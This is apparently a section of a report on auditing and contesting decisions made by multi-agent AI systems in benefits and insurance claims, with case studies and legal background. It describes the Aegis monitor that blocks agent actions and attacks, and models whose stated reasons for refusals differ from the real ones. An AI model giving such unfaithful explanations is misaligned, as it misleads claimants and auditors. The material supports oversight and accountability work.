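Logs should include searches that found nothing, which builders can easily forget to record. If an agent's unsuccessful search for a second payslip isn't logged, nobody can later tell whether the payslip wasn't there or no agent looked for it.

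Storing each agent's outputs matters more than being able to rerun the case. A rerun may give a different answer, so outsiders need the stored outputs to establish what an agent wrote when the case was decided.

### Why a written explanation isn't proof

A language model's explanation of a refusal is generated text, and it need not match the computation behind the decision. The model can give plausible reasons that did not influence the refusal. In *InsClaimBench*, models often refused a claim correctly but were mistaken about the grounds, so a correct decision is weak evidence for the reasons given with it.

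An audit agent's summary is further removed from the decision, because it will probably repeat whatever the other agents got wrong or left out.

An auditor can still test an explanation with a counterfactual pair. If the agents' stated reason for a refusal was that the tenant's income was too high, the auditor can lower the income in a copy of the file and run it 20 times. If the system still refuses, something else is causing the refusal. If it approves, the explanation is more credible, but the test doesn't prove what happened in the original run. Ordinary code doesn't need this test because the auditor can repeat the calculation.

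### *Auditable Agents*

Nian, Yuan and colleagues, in *Auditable Agents*, a position paper first published in April 2026, ask what an auditor needs to reach a defensible verdict on an agent's action. They define accountability as the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and who was responsible if it didn't. Auditability means that the system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible, and auditing means reconstructing events from that evidence. Their definition of accountability is narrower than the usual one because it doesn't require anyone to put the mistake right.

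The paper proposes an Auditability Card, a short disclosure with six questions. The answers below are invented ones for the housing benefit.

| Question on the card | A useful answer from the city |
|---|---|
| What actions does the system record? | Every document read, database query, message and payment |
| Which phases does the record cover? | First attempts, retries, escalations and approvals |
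| What policies can a program check from the record? | Whether a caseworker opened the payslip before refusing on income |
| What chain of responsibility is available? | From the planner's task to the agent, the tool and the caseworker |
| What protects the record from changes? | Signed entries, with a copy of the latest fingerprint held outside the city |
| What happens when logs are missing? | A caseworker decides the claim again |

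One missing field can make a policy impossible to check. For example, if a policy requires caseworkers to read the payslips but the system never logs which pages they open, nobody can determine whether they complied, even if the log contains millions of other entries. Nian and colleagues call such a policy undecidable from the record. An auditor should report it as undecidable rather than compliant.

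The paper's measurements support its argument only indirectly. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical, and 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a model. The researchers treat these weaknesses as a rough sign that the projects would also fail the stricter demands of an audit. The scan didn't measure how complete any project's records were.

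A program called Aegis sits between the agent and its tools. It allows each action, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and it writes a signed record. In tests, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action and stopped all 48 attacks that the researchers tried, but it also wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. If a claim involves 20 actions and these errors are independent, about one claim in five would have at least one false stop. The delay is trivial, but the extra work for staff might not be. Aegis is also less reliable at recording who delegated a task than at recording which agent carried it out, which is a serious gap in a multi-agent system.

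The researchers also tried to recover lost information by hiding statistical signals in each agent's wording, so that an auditor with the key could work out which agent wrote which part of a final text. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87% of word fragments correctly. After the researchers removed all agent identifiers, its agent-level attribution was only 21.5 to 24.5%, compared with 0 to 4.17% for other methods. Guessing among four to six agents would be right 17 to 25% of the time, although the other methods' scores suggest that the measure is stricter than this comparison implies. Either way, a city shouldn't rely on this method to replace records it failed to keep.

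All three tests used the researchers' own tools, and none was a complete audit of a working system. The framework covers only policies that a program can check. It can show that a caseworker opened a file, but not that the caseworker fairly judged whether care was "reasonable".

### How a tamper-evident log works

A record is weak evidence if the organisation being audited can change it without anyone noticing. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable, though it doesn't prevent them.

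1. When an agent records a tenant's rent as 200 dollars a week, a program calculates a hash of the entry. A hash is a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Changing one character of the entry produces a completely different hash.
2. The next entry includes that hash, and the program then hashes the new entry as well. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every entry before it.
3. The program signs the latest hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.
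4. Each night, the city sends the latest hash to an organisation it doesn't control, such as the state auditor.

If someone later changes the rent to 200 dollars a month, the entry no longer matches the hash in the entry after it. A person who holds the secret key could recalculate and re-sign everything that follows, but the result wouldn't match the state auditor's copy. Nian and colleagues place signed records at the top of their four-level scale, above hash chains, append-only logs and no protection. But a signature alone is not enough when the organisation under suspicion holds the key. The ledger in Agentic Redux would need an outside copy for the same reason.

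The log also can't show that an entry was true when an agent wrote it, or that every case is in the log. To catch missing cases, the city can number each application on arrival, and an auditor can compare the numbers with the letters and payments that went out.

### Full records and personal data

A full decision record contains personal data such as payslips, rent details and perhaps a hospital letter. Data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR require organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, but an auditor wants nearly the whole record. Using several agents makes this conflict worse, because each agent's prompt may contain another copy of the same payslip. Nian and colleagues suggest selective recording, redaction and restricted access, but they haven't established which of these would leave records good enough for an audit.

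A deployer can remove part of the conflict between keeping an audit log and deleting personal data by storing each document once, encrypted, and putting only a reference and a hash in the log. Auditors can still check the chain of hashes after the deployer deletes the document. Hashing alone does not hide short facts such as dates of birth, because a century has only about 36,500 possible dates and anyone could hash them all to find the match. The program should therefore add a secret random value to each fact before hashing it.

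After the city deletes a payslip, nobody can redecide that case, so the city has to keep the documents at least until the time for appeals and audits has passed. Redaction also limits audits, since an auditor who can't see the language of an application can't test whether the system treated speakers of that language worse.

### Who audits, and what they can demand

| | Internal audit | Independent audit | Regulator's examination |
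|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Usually all records and staff | Whatever the contract or a law provides | Whatever the law entitles the regulator to demand |
| Independence | The auditors work for the deployer | The auditors are outsiders, but the deployer often chooses and pays them | The regulator has no fee at stake, but may lack staff or expertise |
| Power to compel change | Can recommend changes to management | Can criticise, and publish if the contract allows | Can order changes or impose penalties, within its legal powers |

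Internal auditors can check cases every week and probably know the system better than anyone else, but their employer can ignore them. An independent auditor is more credible to a claimant, provided the auditor chooses the cases, can interview caseworkers and may publish the result without permission.

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), outside evaluators of the most advanced AI models describe an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, adds that testing a multi-agent system involves many more sources of variation than testing a single model. Those evaluators mostly try to predict what a model might do, whereas an auditor of past claims has an easier task because the decisions already exist and experts can check them.

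### An audit of one year's decisions

Suppose an independent auditor examines the city's first year. The city decided 12,000 applications, approving 10,800 and refusing 1,200. Another 2,000 people started the online form and never finished it. The auditor randomly selects 300 refusals, 300 approvals and some abandoned forms from the city's full list.

Housing experts decide the 600 completed applications again from the original documents, using the same method as for the test files. They don't see the city's decisions or the facts the agents extracted. The auditor mixes refusals with approvals, because experts who knew a file had been refused might read it with that result in mind.

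People who abandon a form often leave no documents to judge, so the auditor contacts them, helps those who reply to complete an application, and gives the completed applications to the experts.

| Sample | Checked | Finding | Estimate for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 300 | 12 people were owed the benefit | 48 people |
| Approvals | 300 | 3 people were not owed it | 108 people |
| Abandoned forms | 60 replies | 18 people would have qualified | 600 people |

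Based on the 12 errors, an estimated 4% of refusals were wrong, with a plausible range of about 2% to 7%, so the city has broken its 1% limit. The estimate for approvals is very rough. With only three errors in the sample, the true number of wrong approvals could be anywhere from about 20 to more than 300. The auditor also can't pool the samples, because the city approves far more people than it refuses. Pooling would give 15 errors in 600 cases, or 2.5%, whereas the estimated error rate over all 12,000 decisions is 1.3%.

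Counting the abandoned forms changes the audit's result most. The city refused about 0.4% of eligible people who received a decision. When the auditor includes those who gave up, about 5.7% of eligible people did not get the benefit. This estimate assumes that the 60 people who replied are typical, and they may not be.

The auditor then traces each of the 12 wrongful denials. If the agent's facts differ from the experts', the fault began in extraction. If the facts match, the auditor runs the code on them, and a wrong result suggests an error in the rule. If the result is right, the auditor reads the agents' messages to see whether a fact was lost between them, and finally checks what the caseworker did.

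Seven of the 12 wrong refusals might begin with a misread income and two with a wrong rule. In the other three, the agents might have escalated the case without proposing a decision, and the caseworker then misapplied the rules. Caseworkers also signed the first nine, so the city should fix both the original errors and the reviews that missed them. If four of the misread payslips come from one employer, the city should search all its records for that employer, since the sample contains only a quarter of the year's refusals. If the auditor can't trace an error, they should report that as a flaw in the records.

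### New York City's required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The law covers tools such as résumé scanners, so it provides evidence about audit requirements but not about teams of agents.

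Few companies published audits. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, had found published results from only five companies by that September. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices for job candidates.

The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law. Employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether their tool is covered, so a missing report might mean that an employer uses no such tool, believes its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. A claims law that let insurers decide which of their systems were covered would have the same weakness. The audits also compare results only by race and gender, so a tool that ranked everyone badly could pass.

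In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. It also reports that the department had received two complaints and that only three of the auditors' 12 test calls went to the right place. The vendor has an interest in alarming employers, but its figures fit the law firm's description.

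Two complaints in two years are a poor measure of compliance, because a rejected candidate usually can't tell that a tool ranked them low or that nobody audited it. A tenant who is refused knows about the refusal but may not know that agents prepared it. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that DCWP has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

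A separate state audit in 2026 found that New York City relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use (Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026)), so auditors can't examine a tool that nobody has reported.

### The insurance regulators' pilot

US insurance regulators have started with examinations. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, wrote the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, since renamed the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Twelve states, including California and Florida, began piloting it in March 2026. Its four optional parts cover how much AI an insurer uses, how the insurer governs that AI, the details of its high-risk systems, and those systems' data.

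When an industry representative asked whether the pilot of the tool would be mandatory, Commissioner Humphreys answered that the NAIC had no authority to bind the states (NAIC minutes, 2025). But a state that joins can use the tool within its ordinary legal powers. *What To Do If You Receive A NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (Silverstein, 2026) advises insurers to treat a pilot request as an early examination, because their answers may influence what the regulator looks at next.

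The published results mostly describe how the pilot was run. Some states used the tool within scheduled examinations, and some used it as a separate questionnaire. In draft minutes from the NAIC (2026), one participant called the pilot effective because of the states' engagement and collaboration. These accounts don't report how many wrong decisions examiners found, so they provide little evidence that the tool detects bad claims handling.

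The pilot led to revisions. The regulators published version 5.0 for comment on 31 August, and version 6.0 had received more than 20 comment letters by 30 October. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), dated 18 November, describes version 7.0 as a draft that the working group planned to present for adoption at the meeting of 14 to 17 November.

Under Version 7.0, examiners ask insurers whether reviewers have real authority to reverse a decision, whether they are qualified, and whether override and escalation rates show that the review works. Examiners can also request documents to corroborate the answers. But a 1% override rate could mean either that the system is very accurate or that staff aren't reading its drafts. Examiners could tell which by also asking how many errors staff caught when some were planted in the drafts as a test.

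Other changes narrow the tool. The regulators dropped a separate question about agents and another about testing for proxies, such as a postcode that can stand in for race. They also let examiners leave out rule-based systems and fixed formulas, reasoning that insurers' rate filings already give regulators enough oversight. That reasoning is much weaker for claims, since rate filings deal with prices. Robodebt and MiDAS both ran on fixed rules, and an examiner who skipped the rule-based code in a multi-agent system could miss the same kind of fault.

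Bank regulators are moving in a similar direction. In September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released its own guide for examiners. The guide creates no new duties, and the conference describes it as discretionary, according to the National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* (2026).

### Monitoring after release

An annual audit may find a fault 11 months after it began, so the deployer also has to watch for drift, a gradual change that makes the original test results a poor guide to current decisions. Landlords might adopt a new tenancy form, for example, or more applicants might have irregular pay. The nightly test files can reveal a change in the model but not in the applicants, because the files stay the same. The city should therefore also track the share of live applications with missing payslips, the share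 in each language and the share that the agents escalate.

Counts of refusals are an imprecise way to detect faults. If the city refuses 10% of 1,000 applications a month, the monthly total will vary by chance between about 81 and 119. A new fault that wrongly refused 20 more people would raise the total to around 120, which is barely unusual. But experts who checked 100 of those 120 refusals would find about 17 wrong ones.

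Complaint and reversal rates are easy to collect but can mislead. Suppose 12 of 100 refused tenants appeal and six win. If the city then makes its appeal form longer, four might appeal and two win. Reversals would fall by two-thirds and the reversal rate would stay at 50%, but the decisions would be no better. The city should publish the numbers of refusals, appeals and reversals together. It should also look for the cause of each reversal, because two with the same cause may be the first sign of a fault that affects many other people.

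The city can add more signals to the stopping conditions it wrote for the staged release. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Signal | Investigate | Return all claims to caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' check of 100 refusals a month | Three errors | Four errors |
| Monthly refusals, normally about 100 | More than 120 | More than 130 with no known cause |
| Reversals on appeal | Two with the same cause | The cause affects claims the city can't identify |
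| Nightly test files | Any changed decision | 2% of decisions changed |
| Decision records | One missing or altered entry | Staff can't reconstruct a sample of cases |

In version 7.0 of their tool, the regulators similarly ask insurers which changes trigger a new approval, revalidation or closer monitoring. *The NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot Closes Next Month* (2026), by the compliance-software vendor Monitaur, describes a presentation at the regulators' August meeting about evidence that controls work in practice. An insurer that uses agents would have to show that it can stop the system and return it to a safe earlier state. A dated record of a practice shutdown would be better evidence than a policy stating that a shutdown is possible.

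Someone outside the project team should have the authority to suspend the system, because the team will usually want to keep it running. If the city knows the cause of a fault, such as one employer's payslips, that person can suspend only part of the system. Otherwise, they should suspend all of it. Before anyone repairs the agents, the city should save the faulty version and its records, which it will need if it has to reopen past cases.

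## How can a person contest a decision, and who answers for it?

A person who has just lost a benefit can't wait for the next audit, because their rent may be due before then. They need to know what the decision was based on, who will review it and what they will live on in the meantime.

### One case from notice to hearing

On 30 June 2020, San Diego County told a man who lived alone and worked at Target that his benefit from CalFresh, California's version of SNAP, would stop at the end of July. The decision on his appeal appears in the appendix to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026). The decision doesn't mention an AI system, but any system that decides benefits would need the same steps.

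The county's stated reason was that his "gross income exceeds the gross income limit for a household of one". He asked for a hearing six days later, and because he met the deadline, the county kept paying him while he waited. At a telephone hearing on 16 September, the county's representative explained the calculation. The claimant's monthly income was $2,678.41, made up of $728.11 in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit. The standard limit was $1,354, and a higher limit for some households was $2,082.

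The man accepted the figures but said someone had told him that unemployment benefit wouldn't count. The rules do count it, so he lost, and he acknowledged that he might have to repay what he had received since July. A reason that listed both incomes might have cleared up the misunderstanding in June and spared him that debt.

### A useless notice and a useful one

Suppose a tenant who earns 1,000 dollars a month applies for the city's housing benefit, which has an income limit of 1,800 dollars. The extraction agent records her pay as covering two weeks. The code multiplies it by 2.15, and the city refuses her on an income of 2,150 dollars. It could send her this letter:

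> We have carefully assessed your application with the help of advanced AI tools. Unfortunately, you do not meet the financial criteria for this benefit. You may appeal within 30 days.

Or it could send this one:

> The only reason we refused your application is that we counted your income as 2,150 dollars a month, and the limit for one person is 1,800 dollars (rule 12). The payslip you sent on 3 May shows 1,000 dollars, which we treated as two weeks' pay. Software read your payslip and drafted the decision, and a caseworker approved it. If we have a fact wrong, you can phone us or write on the back of this letter by 14 June, and a different caseworker will then look at your documents. If you still disagree, you can appeal to the housing tribunal for free.

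The tenant can answer the longer letter in one sentence: "I am paid once a month." After reading the shorter one, she can't tell whether the problem is her wages or her savings, and she may spend a week collecting bank statements that don't help.

Ordinary code should fill in the reason in the decision letter from the decision record, giving the rule that was not met and the facts behind it, because a language model's explanation may not be the real reason. The letter should also give every ground the city relies on. Otherwise, the tenant may win the argument about her income and then be refused again over her tenancy agreement.

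A decision based on suspected fraud is harder to explain, because the agency may have good reason to keep its detection methods secret. But it can keep them secret and still tell the applicant which fact it doesn't believe, which an honest applicant needs to know in order to respond.

### What should happen when she objects

The city should be able to correct a simple factual error without a formal appeal. In a multi-agent system, the wrong pay period may appear in the extraction agent's output, in a message to the payout agent and in a summary for the caseworker. If a caseworker corrects only one of these, a later step may bring the error back. The city should correct the fact once, prevent any agent from overwriting it, and rerun every step that depends on it.

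If the dispute is about more than a simple fact, a new caseworker has to decide the claim afresh. Running the agents again isn't enough, since they may well misread the payslip in the same way. The caseworker should get the original documents and the tenant's objection, and decide before reading the earlier decision. The caseworker will still know that the city refused the claim, because people rarely appeal approvals, but won't start from the figure of 2,150 dollars.

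The man in San Diego would have gone about six weeks without food benefits before his hearing if the county had stopped paying in July. A new applicant has no payments to continue, so the city would need something else, such as a provisional award or an agreement with the landlord to delay eviction. The notice should warn applicants that they may have to repay a provisional award if they lose, and the city could limit how much it recovers.

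The last step is a tribunal that the deployer doesn't control, with power to see the records and replace the decision. In Medicare Advantage, a case reaches an independent reviewer automatically when the insurer upholds its own refusal. KFF notes that Medicaid managed care and the Affordable Care Act marketplaces don't have this automatic step. In 2025 the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplaces. The prospect of outside review may make insurers check their refusals more carefully, although the three markets also differ in other ways.

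### Can software check the reasons?

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tested whether a program could detect a notice whose reason doesn't support the decision. They used OpenAI's o1 model to translate the CalFresh rules into logical statements, for example that an applicant whose gross income exceeds the limit for the household's size is not eligible. Each statement includes a reference to its section of the state manual. The model then translated the county's reason into the same form. A solver, a program that checks whether statements can all be true together, compared the rules with the reason, the facts and the decision. When these conflict, the solver returns a small set of the rules involved.

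The researchers took 50 published hearing decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. For each case, they wrote a second version with the same reason but the opposite outcome. In the second version of the San Diego man's case, he was approved because he earned too much. The system classified about 98% of the 100 versions correctly, and all its errors were in the student cases.

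It was much worse at naming the rule involved. Its scores ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed and irrelevant rules lower the score. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla report that the results consistently included the right rule. If they always did, a score of 0.51 means that only about a third of the rules named in the income cases were the right ones.

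The reversed cases are also very easy to detect, because a county is unlikely to write that it approved someone for earning too much. Real notices are more likely to omit a ground or rely on a wrong fact. The test assumed that all 50 original reasons were valid, and each case depended on a single rule. The test therefore doesn't show that the system can find a defective notice among real ones, although the paper's abstract suggests that it can.

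A reason can also be consistent with the rules and still be false. The tenant's refusal would pass the check, because 2,150 is more than 1,800. Since one model translated both the rules and the reasons, the same misreading could appear in both and go unnoticed. The method is more promising as a quick check before a letter goes out, to stop any letter whose reason contradicts its outcome.

### Why appeals are weak evidence of accuracy

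Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests for advance approval in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the refusals appealed.

People appealed only 11.5% of refusals. Of those, 80.7% were overturned, or about 9% of all refusals (0.115 × 0.807). This doesn't show that four in five refusals were wrong, because nobody appealed the other 88.5%. Even if every overturned refusal was wrong and every upheld one was right, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 9% to 98%.

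The share of appeals that succeed does not show how many decisions were wrong, because people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims and 400 of the refusals are wrong. If 80 of those 400 people appeal and win, and 20 of the other 600 appeal and lose, the reversal rate is 80%. Now suppose that only 100 refusals are wrong, but 80 of those people appeal because their doctors help them, and all 80 win. With the same 20 unsuccessful appeals, the insurer would publish identical appeal figures, although it made a quarter as many mistakes.

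The type of care makes a large difference too. The inspector general of the US health department studied requests for care after a hospital stay. The first three columns below come from KFF's summary of the findings, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), and the last is the product of the two before it.

| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appealed refusals overturned | All refusals overturned |
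|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Decisions about nursing facilities look far worse than the others when judged by the reversal rate, but the figures are much closer together when reversals are counted as a share of all refusals. Neither column shows how many refusals were wrong.

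A reversal may also mean only that the doctor sent a missing document, or that the insurer had reasons unrelated to the merits. KFF points out that if the independent reviewer disagrees with a plan, the plan's public quality rating suffers, so the plan may prefer to approve the few cases that people appeal.

Still, a 95% reversal rate is a good reason to investigate. HHS OIG's 2026 report on nursing facilities, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, concludes that some patients were initially refused necessary care and raises concerns about those who never appealed. Insurers refused 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of those from everyone else. Only a random sample of refusals, including those never appealed, would show how many were wrong.

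### The lawsuit over nH Predict

UnitedHealth is defending a lawsuit over nH Predict, a program from its subsidiary naviHealth that predicts patients' care needs. The case raises the question of whether software or a doctor made the decision, which also arises with teams of language-model agents, although nH Predict is not one.

Patients and families sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the program to refuse rehabilitation care while knowing that it had "a 90% error rate", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. A commentator in WLRN's *The 'unintended consequences' of using AI in health insurance coverage decisions* said the allegation was that nine in ten predictions are reversed when patients appeal. A reversal rate among appeals can't establish the program's overall error rate.

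The inspector general's figures don't settle the matter. In June 2024, insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's denials of nursing facility admission that were appealed. UnitedHealth's rate was 99.7%, according to the Becker's article *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. But the rate across all 19 organisations studied was 95%, and the report's summary doesn't mention nH Predict.

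The court has let the plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's policy documents said "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the plaintiffs say the company broke this promise. UnitedHealth Group denies any liability in its *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026). A spokesperson for Optum, another part of the group, said the tool is not used to make coverage determinations (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

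The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) left that dispute for later. It required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and how an internal AI board reviewed it. UnitedHealth doesn't have to disclose the source code, the data, or the rules and medical guidelines behind the program, so even with lawyers and a court order, the patients won't see everything they would need to test it themselves.

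The order also says a Senate investigation confirmed that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a reason to examine the program, but other changes at the company could have contributed to it.

On 1 September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). Under *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and the case is to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may change, because the court asked both sides in its September order to propose extensions. The orders and filings contain no finding on whether nH Predict decided anyone's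 coverage or how often it was wrong.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, many parents objected when the tax administration demanded back the allowance it had paid towards their childcare costs, but for years objecting did little to help them. Parents who couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the costs could lose the allowance for the whole year, even if only a small part was unproven. Some owed tens of thousands of euros. The administration treated many as fraudsters and refused them ordinary payment plans.

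From 2013 a risk model helped choose which applications staff would check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these staff received no explanation of why an application had scored high. One of the model's indicators was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory. In 2021 the authority fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros for this and other misuse of nationality data. But the demands for full repayment came from officials' reading of the law, so a more accurate model would not have prevented them.

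The usual routes for correcting mistakes failed. In 2017 the national ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 families, criticised long delays in handling their objections, and recommended compensation, which the families waited more than two years to receive. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so parents who appealed to an outside tribunal could still lose. The parliamentary inquiry's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), found that the administration, parliament and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021.

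At that time, the usual estimate was that about 26,000 parents had been harmed. Nearly 70,000 later applied for redress, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. It offered each of them at least 30,000 euros, cancelled many of their debts and added payments for their children. Parents with larger losses could claim more, but officials had to assess those claims individually, and many parents were still waiting in 2025. The flat payment was much faster but depended little on how much a family had lost.

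### Who answers for the mistake?

Five parties could have contributed to the refusal of the tenant with the misread payslip.

| Party | What it controls | Possible contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The model and its updates | Changed the model without notice, and the new version misreads pay periods |
| System developer | Instructions, handovers and code | Included no check on whether the hourly wage was plausible |
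| Deployer | Permitted cases, testing and staffing | Stopped running the nightly test files |
| Reviewer | The decision on one file | Approved the draft without opening the payslip |
| Senior official | Release, budget and caseloads | Required each caseworker to finish 100 files a day |

The tenant shouldn't have to work out who was at fault. She applied to the city, which has the power to grant or refuse the benefit. The city doesn't transfer the duty that comes with this power merely by buying software or dividing the work among agents, which can't pay her compensation or answer to a tribunal.

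In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer sought compensation after the airline's website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him. The case involved one chatbot and a small sum, but the reasoning would be just as strong if several agents had produced the answer.

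Contracts determine who bears the cost of a fault. Suppose the developer caused the fault, and it costs the city 100,000 dollars in back payments and staff time. If the contract caps the developer's liability at 40,000 dollars, the city pays the other 60,000. The cap does not reduce what the city owes the tenants. A deployer should also use the contract to secure what it will need after a fault, such as advance notice of model changes, access to the agents' messages and help with finding the affected cases.

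The caseworker is the easiest person to blame because their signature is the most visible contribution to the decision. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because the human operator absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over. Planted errors can help the city judge whether the blame is fair. If one caseworker misses 60% of them and colleagues with similar files miss 10%, the city should look at that caseworker's work. If everyone misses about 60%, the cause is more likely the caseload, the screen or the training, and the senior official who approved those conditions should answer for them.

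### A dossier for every system

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes ways to make US agencies that use AI more accountable. Federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in their latest inventory. Caputo argues that an overseer must be able to understand a decision and identify who is responsible for it.

The main proposal is a Model and System Dossier, which an agency would add to its official record whenever it relies on a new AI system to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would describe the system's role, data, test results, monitoring and changes. It would also name who owns the system, who can authorise changes and who acts when problems arise. It would also cover whether human reviewers use their discretion, which would help show whether a reviewer's signature reflects their own judgment.

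A "material-model-change trigger" would require a new legal process when an update effectively changes the rule the system applies. For instance, if a new model started to count occasional gifts from relatives as income, some tenants would lose their housing benefit even though nobody had changed the written rules. Routine updates would only go in the change log.

Courts would also give weight to an agency's audits of its AI, which Caputo calls "deference to audit". One good evaluation could support many decisions, so oversight would cost less per case. But a court might treat a good audit as an answer to an individual complaint. Even if an audit finds that 99% of refusals are right, one in every hundred people refused is still owed the benefit. Claimants therefore need the record of the decision in their own case as well as the dossier. Caputo's proposals are for US administrative law, and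 Caputo acknowledges that agencies and courts might not be able to implement them well.

### Correcting everyone hit by the same fault

If the tenant wins, the city knows that its system can misread monthly pay. Suppose it searches its records and finds that the fault led it to refuse 16 people and underpay 25 others. If 12% of those refused appeal, as in Medicare Advantage, that is about two of the 16. The 25 who were underpaid may never suspect a mistake. If none of them appeal, a city that corrects only successful appeals would leave about 39 of the 41 without money it knows it owes them.

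The deployer should therefore treat a confirmed fault as a reason to reopen every case it may have affected, even if the law requires less. Staff can search the decision records for the faulty model version, the type of document and the dates, then check the original payslips. They should include approvals, because an overstated income can reduce an award without causing a refusal. Rerunning the cases through the repaired system can help sort them, but a person should check a sample of the decisions that stay the same, in case the repair missed some errors.

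The city should then pay people without making them apply. The Dutch scheme relied largely on parents to come forward, which was hard for families who had stopped trusting the government. The city should write to each person to explain what went wrong, how much it owes them and how to challenge the new amount, and staff should phone or visit people who don't reply. Some people, such as tenants who were evicted, will have lost more than the benefit, and they need a way to claim for that too.

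The same search may reveal people the city overpaid. Demanding the money back would make them pay for the city's error. Where the law allows, the city could write off each of these debts unless the person knowingly gave false information. Robodebt and MiDAS are strong reasons to have a person verify each debt before the city sends any demand.

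## What do European Union and United Kingdom law require?

In the EU and the UK, a person who loses a benefit or an insurance payment can usually demand a human review if software made the decision alone. If a caseworker or claims handler made it with software's help, the claimant has fewer rights under data protection law. A claimant's rights can therefore depend on whether the caseworker or handler actually made the decision.

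The EU has two main laws on the subject. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted automated decisions about people since 2018. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for organisations that build or use certain AI systems, but the duties that matter most for benefits don't apply until December 2027. The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and changed its rules on automated decisions in a 2025 law.

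### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Refusing a tenant housing benefit has a legal effect. National Law Review gives loss of income and denial of insurance as further examples. A refusal to pay for spoiled food may be too minor to count. Article 22 describes a right not to be subject to such decisions, but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reads it as a ban that applies even if the person never objects.

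An organisation can't escape the ban by adding a token reviewer. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A caseworker who signs 100 refusals a day without opening the payslips probably fails that test.

The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. An insurer will find it hard to show that automation is necessary for the contract, because insurers have long decided claims without it. The insurer has a better argument when thousands of claims arrive after a storm. A benefits agency has no contract with the applicant, and an applicant who needs the money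 for rent can hardly consent freely, so the agency will usually need a law that authorises the automation.

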